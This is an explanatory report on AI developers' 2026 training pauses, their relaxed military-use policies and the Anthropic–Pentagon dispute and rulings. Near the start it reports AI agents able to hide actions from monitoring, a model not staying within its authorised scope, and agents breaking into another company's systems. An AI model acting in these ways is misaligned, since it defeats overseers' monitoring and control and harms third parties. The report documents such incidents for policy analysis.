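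*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not disclose this until 23 October. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported flaws they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One flaw would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

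The hold on GPT-6.1 Astra has lasted longer. Reuters reported in September, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. On 18 November OpenAI said it was still holding the model back to meet its safety standards. The company has kept releasing other models. It published a system card for GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October and lists GPT-6.1 Sol among its latest models.

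### Anthropic and Meta

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic said in August that its most capable models did not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its Risk Report. OpenAI announced its first pause four days later. Anthropic did pause its higher-risk training environments in 2026, a narrower step than stopping work on a model. Meta delayed a model in its Muse series.

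Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has defended the company's record by listing decisions it made, including very aggressive biology filters, a delay to its Mythos model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. The blogger thezvi agrees that these decisions were costly, but adds that other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them.

The filters are the most useful item on the list because the marginal-risk argument applies most strongly to safeguards like them. Customers who find Claude too restrictive can go to a competitor, so Anthropic loses business by keeping the filters.

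Amodei was answering a critic, Nathan Calvin, whose own list included $500 billion in deals for computing power and the end of Anthropic's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop. Both lists could be accurate, because a company can keep its filters on while competing as hard as it can to build the next model.

### How much peacetime pauses say about a war

OpenAI's pauses show that a leading developer can stop valuable work without a promise from its rivals to do the same. They also provide a small test of Anthropic's argument that a developer pausing alone may let careless ones take the lead. In August, OpenAI paused, Anthropic said it had no need to, and OpenAI still released a new flagship model within weeks. But a two-week pause is too short for a rival to take the lead, and Anthropic would deny being careless. The test provides little evidence about the effects of a pause of a year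 or more.

OpenAI also had reasons to pause besides the risk of catastrophe. Its agents had broken into another company's systems, it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and several of its safety leaders had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused. He thought the length and rigour of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify a model's alignment internally.

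In a war, some of those reasons would weaken. Employees who would resign over a reckless product launch might accept the same risk to help their country. The government's position would also matter more. In August OpenAI voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay Astra, and a White House official confirmed this to Axios without any reported objection. An administration that wanted to use Astra's hacking ability against China might well object.

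OpenAI paused mainly because its models were acting without authorisation, and a rival's carelessness does little to justify accepting that danger. An army would not want a model that escapes its controls either. Pauses to fix containment may therefore be the kind of restraint most likely to survive a war, though they would probably be shorter. Such pauses are much weaker evidence of whether OpenAI would keep its misuse filters if a Chinese developer released an equally capable model without any.

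In September, OpenAI made a general commitment to slow or stop developing or deploying any system it could not sufficiently safeguard. The commitment contains no exception for rivals. However, it applies when there is an "unacceptable safety risk", and in a war OpenAI could decide that a greater risk was acceptable.

### Calls to slow down together

Several developers have said they would rather slow down together. In July 2026 they signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and Axios says all the frontier AI companies signed it. Axios called "pacing" an anodyne term and noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, defended the idea, arguing that pacing means giving laboratories enough time to meet reasonable safety standards rather than a delay of fixed length.

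In June, Anthropic had set out its conditions for a stronger measure, a halt to development. According to Money.bg's *Наближава ли Денят Х*, a Bulgarian news report, the company said it would support a halt only if the other leading, well-funded laboratories, in several countries, stopped under the same conditions and could all verify that the others had done so. Anthropic thought an effective slowdown would probably be good, but repeated its objection to one company stopping alone.

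This condition works like a competitor clause. Anthropic would stop if everyone else did, so a single laboratory that refused, or that nobody could inspect, would prevent the halt. In practice, the laboratories in "several countries" would have to include China's. Inspectors might conceivably visit Chinese data centres under a peacetime treaty, but neither side seems likely to allow this during a war.

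Amodei argued for restraint again in September, in an essay entitled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. But Anthropic's support for restraint has limits. After the White House agreed a set of voluntary accords with AI companies, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place", according to Calvin's list. If Anthropic believes that, it has a reason to keep developing AI whenever a rival is close, whether or not there is a war.

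Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and President Trump both rejected calls for a slowdown. Zuckerberg's refusal can be reconciled with Meta's conduct, since a company can delay one unsafe product and still oppose a limit on the whole industry. Trump's refusal is the bigger obstacle to a slowdown, because American companies could not arrange inspections in China without their government. A developer that wanted to slow down during a war would therefore probably have to do so alone, and Anthropic has said it sees little point in that.

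## How bans on military use were lifted in 2024 and 2025

Between January 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI and Google dropped published limits on military work, while Anthropic and Meta kept theirs but made exceptions for governments. By July 2025, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI each had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

The limits on military use were in usage policies or, in Google's case, a statement of principles. Relaxing them did not in itself weaken a developer's tests for catastrophic risk or the safeguards required after a bad test result. Most of the harms at issue were also different from the ones those tests cover. For example, an army using a model could bomb the wrong house and kill a family without the model crossing any threshold in a safety policy.

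### OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare"

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned activity with a high risk of physical harm, and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The version that replaced it that day prohibited customers from harming themselves or others and listed developing or using weapons as an example, but no longer mentioned "military and warfare".

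OpenAI did not announce the deletion. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) made it public two days later. The company said it had rewritten the whole page to make it clearer and more readable. Its spokesperson, Niko Felix, declined to say whether the rule against harm covered all military use. He later said that OpenAI wanted to do some national-security work, such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Verdict quotes the company as saying it had been unclear whether the old policy's wording on "military" use allowed such projects.

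That was a good reason to clarify the ban but not to delete it, since OpenAI could have exempted cyber defence and kept the rest. But the old ban may not have restrained much in practice. The Intercept found signs that US military personnel were already using custom versions of ChatGPT for paperwork, and in 2023 OpenAI would not tell the publication whether it would enforce the ban. The deletion probably mattered more for what OpenAI itself could sell to the Pentagon.

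The Intercept asked several experts about the new wording. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written a paper with OpenAI researchers, said that the company now emphasised legality over safety, but that much weapons development and warfare is lawful. She expected inaccurate models to cause more civilian casualties. Sarah Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, thought the timing of the change notable, given the use of AI in targeting civilians in Gaza.

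Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology and a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, noted that the narrower wording allowed OpenAI to support military operations as long as it did not help develop a weapon, narrowly defined. She thought it would be disingenuous to contribute to a warfighting system and claim to have no part in its weapons.

### OpenAI's work with Anduril and the Pentagon

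OpenAI first justified military work more fully nine months after it deleted the ban. On 24 October 2024, the day the White House published a memorandum on AI and national security, OpenAI (2024) argued that democracies should keep the lead in AI and that the technology could help them deter adversaries. It said that its policies still prohibited using its models to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons, and that its product policy and national security teams would review each proposed use.

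Six weeks later OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, an American maker of drones and other military equipment. Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024) reported that the companies would train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drones, so that the system could "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats in real time". Unmanned Airspace's *Anduril teams with OpenAI to develop and deploy AI-enabled C-UAS technology* quotes Anduril's press release, which said the "accelerating race" between the United States and China made this a pivotal moment.

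Shooting down a drone destroys property, and OpenAI had said in October that its policies did not allow that. It presumably thought the rule did not apply to defending people from attack. That is a sensible reading, but customers could not have known it from the October statement.

OpenAI employees objected on an internal forum within hours. They doubted the technology would stay limited to drones and, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism*, asked how the company would prevent its use against crewed aircraft. One employee wrote that using AI even for defence militarised it. In the same message, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Partners with Anduril, Leaving Some Employees Concerned Over Militarization of AI*, the employee pointed out that Skynet, the AI system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, also began as an air-defence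 system.

OpenAI's leaders defended the deal by saying that the work had a limited, defensive purpose. This did not really answer the employees, who wanted to know what would restrict the technology to that purpose once Anduril had it.

The Pentagon itself became an OpenAI customer in June 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced a pilot contract worth up to $200 million and described it mainly as a way to improve administration. Its examples were health care for service members and their families, data on programmes and purchasing, and "proactive cyber defense". All uses had to comply with OpenAI's usage policies.

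The Pentagon described the contract differently, saying in a statement quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI wins $200 million US defense contract* (2025) that OpenAI would develop prototypes for "both warfighting and enterprise domains". Both descriptions may be accurate, since one contract can cover hospital records and battle planning. But anyone relying on OpenAI's announcement would not have learned that the contract included warfighting. Only seventeen months earlier, the company's usage policy had banned "military and warfare".

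### Google's pledge after Project Maven

Google limited military use of its AI in response to staff protests over Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used the company's image-recognition technology to analyse drone footage. In April 2018, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter against the project, warning that it would "irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent" (AI Business, 2018). Dozens of employees resigned the following month (Kelleher, 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*).

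Google decided not to renew the contract. Days after confirming this, AP reported, the company published a set of AI principles. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called them "concrete standards". Google listed four kinds of technology it would not design or deploy:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, though it could accept a material risk of harm if the benefits substantially outweighed it
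- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people or directly facilitate injury
- surveillance that breaks international norms
- technologies with a purpose contrary to human rights or generally accepted international law

The pledge was narrower than OpenAI's later ban because it did not exclude military customers. Google said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' health care, and search and rescue. The pledge might not have ruled out Project Maven, because Google could have argued that analysing footage does not "directly facilitate" injury. Employees who believed the analysis would improve the targeting of drone strikes would have disagreed.

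On 4 February 2025 Google removed the entire list. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the new principles promise "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" and refer to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Google thus kept the idea behind the old list's last item as a general aim but dropped the specific promises on weapons and surveillance.

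In Google's *Responsible AI*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the change. They wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership amid increasingly complex geopolitics, and that "democracies should lead in AI development". They argued that companies and governments that share democratic values should therefore work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security". OpenAI had used almost the same words about democracies three months earlier. Hassabis and Manyika also wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that bodies such as the G7 had since published common principles.

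Their argument is incomplete. Someone could agree that democracies should lead and still think Google should refuse to build weapons, as it had for almost seven years while working with the military in other areas. To justify dropping the pledge, Hassabis and Manyika would have to show that democracies might fall behind without Google's help on weapons, but they don't mention weapons. Their argument is even weaker on surveillance, because competition with authoritarian states is no reason to abandon a promise to respect international norms.

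Their post listed three new tenets under the heading "Updating AI Principles" but did not mention the promises Google had removed. When the news agency AFP asked about those promises, a spokesperson referred it to the same post, according to Fortune (2025). Senator Markey complained in a letter to Google, published by his office, that the post came closest to mentioning the change in a vague line about pursuing AI responsibly.

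The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American civil-liberties group, accused Google of breaking its promise and warned in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) that the new language was vague enough to allow work on weapons and surveillance.

In the same post, on the day it dropped its weapons pledge, Google announced an update to its safety policy, the Frontier Safety Framework. The update strengthened parts of the policy by adding recommendations on where to focus protection against model theft, a procedure for preventing misuse of dangerous capabilities, and an approach to AI systems that might deliberately undermine human control.

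### Meta's exception for the United States and its allies

Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama, its family of openly available models, banned use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications" and for espionage, according to NDTV. In November 2024 Meta made an exception for US defence agencies and their contractors, and for similar bodies in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but kept the ban for everyone else.

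Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced the exception without mentioning the ban. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024) said Meta was "pleased to confirm" that it was making Llama available for national-security work. He named 14 partner companies, including Anduril, Lockheed Martin and Palantir. Some uses he described were routine, such as summarising aircraft maintenance documents for technicians. Others were closer to combat, such as Scale AI's adaptation of Llama to help plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities.

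One of Clegg's reasons was that China and other competitors were racing to develop their own open models. He argued that a global standard would emerge with or without the United States, so American models should prevail. This is a better argument for spreading Llama widely than for letting armies use it, since a standard for civilian software does not depend on military customers. It also suited Meta, whose model would benefit if the American standard won.

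Clegg did not say what the new customers were still forbidden to do. He left it to the countries using the technology to act ethically and in line with international law. Meta would also have difficulty enforcing any remaining limits, because customers can run Llama on their own computers. IBM, one of the partners, was bringing it to national-security agencies' "self-managed data centers".

### Anthropic's exceptions for selected agencies

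Anthropic began making exceptions in June 2024, five months before Meta. It allowed a few "carefully selected" agencies to use Claude for legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence. Its examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and giving early warning of military activity so that diplomats could try to prevent it. Anthropic said that these agencies were still subject to its other restrictions, including those on weapons design or use, disinformation campaigns, censorship and malicious hacking.

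Anthropic loosened its rules by making exceptions. Its usual rules still applied to every customer whose contract did not say otherwise, and even a selected agency had to ask for each further use. If the contract ended, the agency would return to the usual rules without any change of policy. Google instead repealed its limit, so an agency that wants help with a weapon no longer has to ask Google to depart from its principles. Google would have to adopt a new rule to restore the limit.

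Meta's exception covered the whole American defence establishment and its contractors, with no stated limit on the purpose, so for those customers it was close to a repeal of the ban. Anthropic's exceptions were much narrower, but they were in contracts, and the public knew only what the company chose to say about them.

Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) lists what the company considers before granting an exception: whether the model suits the task, the agency's legal powers, the agency's willingness to keep talking to Anthropic, the safeguards against misuse and mistakes, and the degree of independent and democratic oversight. These criteria are reasonable, but Anthropic alone judges whether an agency meets them.

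The same page limits the exceptions to models at ASL-2, which need less protection under Anthropic's safety policy than those at ASL-3. Read literally, this would rule out exceptions for the models that Anthropic has placed under ASL-3 since May 2025. The limit dates from 2024, and it is unclear whether Anthropic still applied it or had left the old wording in place. If Anthropic did still apply the limit, its safety policy would have restricted which models an intelligence agency could use. None of the other companies' announcements included such a restriction.

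In November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir, a defence software company, agreed to offer Claude for national-security work through Amazon's cloud, as Sherwood News reported in *OpenAI strikes deal with Anduril to bring its AI to the battlefield*. According to *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic and Meta both relied on contractors to meet the government's security and procurement requirements. Intermediaries make sales easier, but they could make it harder for Anthropic to see how agencies use Claude.

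### Anthropic's refusal on domestic surveillance

In September 2025 it emerged that Anthropic had turned down requests from contractors working with federal law-enforcement agencies because its policy prohibited domestic surveillance. The Decoder's *Anthropic restricts surveillance use of Claude models, fueling tensions in Washington*, citing Semafor, says the restriction affected agencies such as the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. OpenAI banned only "unauthorized surveillance", which could allow surveillance by agencies with legal authority.

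Two senior officials worried that Anthropic's motives were political and that its vague language let it enforce its rule on domestic surveillance selectively. The complaint about vagueness was fair, because Anthropic did not define "domestic surveillance". An agency planning a project could not know whether it would be allowed to use Claude.

Still, the refusal is the clearest case from this period of a developer keeping a limit to its own disadvantage. Anthropic turned away paying customers and annoyed an administration that was also buying its products. The disagreement grew in 2026, when the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses".

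### xAI and the contracts of July 2025

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each company could receive up to $200 million but might get far less (CDAO 2025). OpenAI's award was probably the one it had announced in June.

The companies were to develop "agentic" systems, which carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. Doug Matty, the office's head, said the Pentagon would use AI in warfighting, intelligence and business systems to maintain its advantage over adversaries. The announcement also listed the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, among the platforms on which the Pentagon was providing AI models, but did not name the models' developers.

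xAI does not appear to have had a ban on military use to lift. It announced its contract together with the news that its products were available for the government to buy, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025). Its chatbot, Grok, had just been in the news for promoting Nazi ideology, as SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon aims to bolster national security with major investments* (2025) noted, but this did not cost xAI the award.

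The July awards are some evidence that competition did not force developers to abandon their limits. Anthropic still prohibited the design and use of weapons, yet its award had the same ceiling as xAI's. At least in 2025, a company could keep specific limits and still get the contract, though not if it refused all military work.

### Reasons and notice

| Developer and date | Limit before | Limit after | Reason given | How the change became public |
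|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | No "military and warfare" or weapons development | No harm to people, including by developing or using weapons | A clearer policy; national-security work such as cyber defence | The press noticed it |
| Anthropic, June 2024 | Usual restrictions applied to government agencies | Selected agencies may analyse foreign intelligence | Beneficial uses by governments | Anthropic described the exceptions and the remaining bans |
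| Meta, November 2024 | No military, warfare or espionage uses | Exception for the US and four allies | American security and competition with China | Meta announced the new customers but not the ban |
| Google, February 2025 | No weapons, and no surveillance that violates international norms | No specific exclusions in the principles | Global competition and democratic leadership | Google announced new principles but not what it had removed |

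All four developers cited national security or government needs in some form, but only Meta named China when it made its change. Google referred to global competition without naming a country. OpenAI moved first, in January 2024, and cited clarity and cyber defence rather than rivals. It made its argument about democracies only after lifting the ban. Executives may have had rivalry with China in mind throughout, but it became prominent as a stated reason only in late 2024.

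None of the developers made its change conditional on a rival's actions. OpenAI's competitor clause at least requires the company to confirm what a particular rival has done. Google and Meta cited competition in general, so they didn't have to prove anything specific and hadn't promised to restore the old limits at any point.

Anthropic gave the fullest notice, because it published both what it now allowed and what it still prohibited. None of the four developers appears to have announced its change in advance. California's disclosure law might not apply to a similar change today, because it covers frameworks for catastrophic risk rather than ordinary usage policies.

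### Limits added later

OpenAI has since added some limits but has not restored the ban it deleted. By October 2025, its *Usage policies* prohibited use for national-security or intelligence purposes "without our review and approval". The current version extends this requirement to law enforcement, and its wording bans the development, procurement or use of weapons, including conventional ones. OpenAI has therefore moved towards Anthropic's approach, in which the company decides which government uses to allow.

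In July 2026, OpenAI published principles for its government and national-security work. According to *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), it held listening sessions across the company, and an outside expert, David Kris, helped with the process. Under the principles, OpenAI will not support mass domestic surveillance, attempts to evade legal oversight, or high-stakes decisions, including the use of force, without appropriate human judgment.

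These limits are more specific than anything OpenAI offered in January 2024, but they allow much more military work than the old ban did. The principles do not categorically rule out offensive operations or help with choosing targets. They do not require a person to approve each action by a weapon, provided that people have made informed decisions about matters such as the target type, area and duration. In 2024, OpenAI's spokesperson said that the military, like anyone else, could not use its technology to injure people or destroy property. Offensive operations would seem to break that rule, so approved government partners presumably work under different terms from ordinary customers.

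As far as is publicly known, Google has not restored its pledge. Google (2026) said in its February report on responsible AI that the principles it updated in 2025 still guided its work. There is also no sign that Meta has withdrawn its exception.

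## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026

In February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic refused to give up two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon barred it from defence work. No other case comes as close to testing whether a developer will keep its limits when its own government demands that it drop them. But both limits were in Anthropic's usage policy for military customers, and its safety policy was not in dispute.

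### From the demand to the designations

The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national-security customers, since March 2025. By January 2026 the usage policy for this work allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection.

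In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two. It made these concessions even though the Pentagon does not seem to have threatened it until February 2026.

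On 9 January, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the Secretary of Defense), ordered the department to include an "any lawful use" clause in every contract to buy AI services. From then on, Anthropic was asking for an exception to a department-wide rule. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was meanwhile exchanging draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

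Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He said he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk if it did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that it was too important to do without. On 26 February Amodei wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

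At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", a ban that would have covered work unrelated to defence.

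On 4 March Anthropic received two letters dated 3 March. According to Mondaq, which publishes law firms' briefings, one relied on a defence procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, and the other on 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That same morning Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, saying, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it did not receive a written determination dated 3 March until 19 March, ten days after it sued over both designations.

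### Who should decide

The Pentagon's best argument is that by forbidding a lawful use, a supplier overrules people who answer to the public. Voters choose the president and Congress writes the laws on war and surveillance, but nobody elected Anthropic. Amodei accepted part of this argument in his February statement, writing that military decisions belong to the department, not private companies.

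The argument also has a practical side. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Pentagon in the case, wrote that a vendor creates "operational uncertainty" when it keeps control over lawful military uses of a critical tool (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). Michael said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. A commander under missile attack could not sensibly wait for a company's approval.

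But the Pentagon has also said it does not intend to use Claude for either excluded purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the two limits would have restricted it little in the near term. The Pentagon could still reasonably object to the precedent, because other vendors might ask for their own limits.

Anthropic defended its two limits on different grounds. On weapons, it argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. In a January email, Amodei said his proposals came from knowledge of how the models fail, not from second-guessing the military's expertise. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address". For example, an agency might lawfully hold scattered records about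 millions of people but, without AI, have too few analysts to piece them together. Anthropic also thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

The argument about weapons is easier for a vendor to make, because a manufacturer should know how its product fails. But it would no longer hold if the models became reliable enough, and the Pentagon can run its own tests. The argument about surveillance doesn't depend on reliability, but it rests on a political judgement that the law is out of date. Congress is the obvious body to update the law, so the objection to unelected executives is strongest against this argument.

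Anthropic could decline to sell and the Pentagon could buy from someone else without either side giving up its principle. Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the transition. The lawsuits arose because the government went further than switching suppliers.

### The California ruling

In March, Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction blocking the two February orders and the § 3252 designation. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. Her main finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. Hegseth had complained in his post of the company's "arrogance" and "rhetoric". In a four-page memorandum, the only analysis behind the designation, Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

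The government's conduct also made its fears hard to believe. It threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude just before calling the company a danger, and Michael pursued a contract with it just after. Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its model for finding software vulnerabilities.

Under § 3252, a supply chain risk is the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national-security system. Lin read this as covering covert acts, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, but Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin replied that the Pentagon decides when to install new versions and tests each one first.

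She also found procedural failures. The record contained no evidence that Hegseth had considered milder measures. The Pentagon's rules assign the risk assessment to its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while negotiating with the company. The government conceded that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic.

None of this protected the two limits. Lin wrote that the Pentagon remained free to choose its AI vendor, so Anthropic won protection from punishment for speaking, but not the right to sell to it on Anthropic's own terms.

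### The D.C. Circuit ruling

Anthropic challenged the other designation in the federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April three judges refused to suspend it while the case continued. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Courts would probably defer to the government at least as much if a developer sued during a war with China.

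At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said that "the model is still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic's best argument is that Claude is too unpredictable to trust with lethal decisions, but the judges' remarks show how the Pentagon can use the same unpredictability as a reason to keep Claude out of military systems altogether.

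Katsas and Rao upheld the designation on 25 September, finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that there was a risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. The majority thought the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might change Claude's design to block functions the department considered necessary and allowed under its contracts. They held that the definition of a supply chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", though they did not doubt the company's "noble intentions" (ETV Bharat, 2026, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*).

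Little evidence supported this fear. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that the government had dropped its claim about altering deployed models and that Anthropic had resolved the earlier refusals. Lin described one such case, in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model.

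The majority also relied on refusals by the model and its safeguards, which are a different kind of restriction from the one in dispute. Anthropic's two limits were contract terms that it had no technical means of enforcing. Still, the fear was not absurd, because a company that can train a model to refuse help with a pathogen could also train it to refuse help with an autonomous drone.

The ruling could affect every major AI developer, since all of them train their models to refuse some requests. If the Pentagon wanted a model to do something it refuses to do, it might call the refusal a supply risk, whatever the developer's reasons. Anthropic says in its petition for a rehearing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

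Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, she argued that Anthropic did fall within the statutory definition of a supply chain risk. This is presumably a slip for "did not", because the majority held that it did. At the May hearing, she had criticised Hegseth's decision.

### How both rulings can stand

| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
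|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Covert sabotage or subversion | Also manipulation with good intentions |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Skipped procedures | Serious enough to matter | Harmless |
| Effect | Blocks the § 3252 designation and the wider bans | Lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own systems and its contractors' work for it |

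The two statutes define the risk differently, so a company could meet one definition but not the other. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the appeals court distinguished Lin's reasoning rather than rejecting it, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions.

The findings on motive and procedure are harder to reconcile, because both courts considered the same events and much the same record. They may have differed partly because Lin, unlike the other court, judged the designation together with the two social media orders, including the ban on all commercial dealings, which looked far more like punishment than a procurement decision did. But that does not explain why one court found it harmless to skip similar steps and the other found it serious.

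Civilian agencies may still buy Claude, and defence contractors may still use it in their commercial work. The Pentagon can order contractors to stop using it on Pentagon contracts, though Mondaq says they have no duty to do so until a contracting officer tells them in writing.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. By 20 November there was no public sign of a decision or a settlement.

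That day Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk. According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost-style account of the interview, he complained that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two limits Lin described. Michael may have meant Anthropic's standard terms, since the company's offer to drop the other restrictions never became a contract.

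### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

Hegseth's January order covered every contract for AI services. If officials followed it, any agreement that OpenAI, Google or xAI has signed since then contains the "any lawful use" clause.

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in a memo to his staff as "safety theater". He also called much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon said about the deal "straight up lies". Amodei had just lost the Pentagon as a customer to OpenAI, so his claims should be checked against the contract.

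OpenAI's July 2026 principles limit the same two uses, though less strictly for weapons. They are compatible with an "any lawful use" clause only if the law already forbids what the principles forbid, the contract gives the principles priority, or OpenAI can technically block the use.

The last possibility has looked riskier since September. If OpenAI's safety layer could stop a lawful task, it would resemble the built-in restrictions that worried the D.C. Circuit more closely than Anthropic's contract terms did. OpenAI would then depend on the Pentagon's goodwill, as Anthropic did until the talks broke down.

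Google and xAI had less to give up, since Google had already dropped its pledge and xAI apparently never made one. Some employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit supporting Anthropic.

Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors to choose from. Anthropic's limits applied only to its own model, and the Pentagon could look for the same help elsewhere. This weakens the case that one developer's refusal can keep a technology out of military hands. A developer faces the same difficulty when it keeps a misuse filter that its rivals lack.

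### Reported use in Venezuela and Iran

Claude reportedly supported two American operations in 2026. The Romanian newspaper Adevărul, in *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, cites an Al Jazeera report that Claude was used in the January operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Freedom Bunker cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. Both accounts are second-hand, and neither explains what Claude did.

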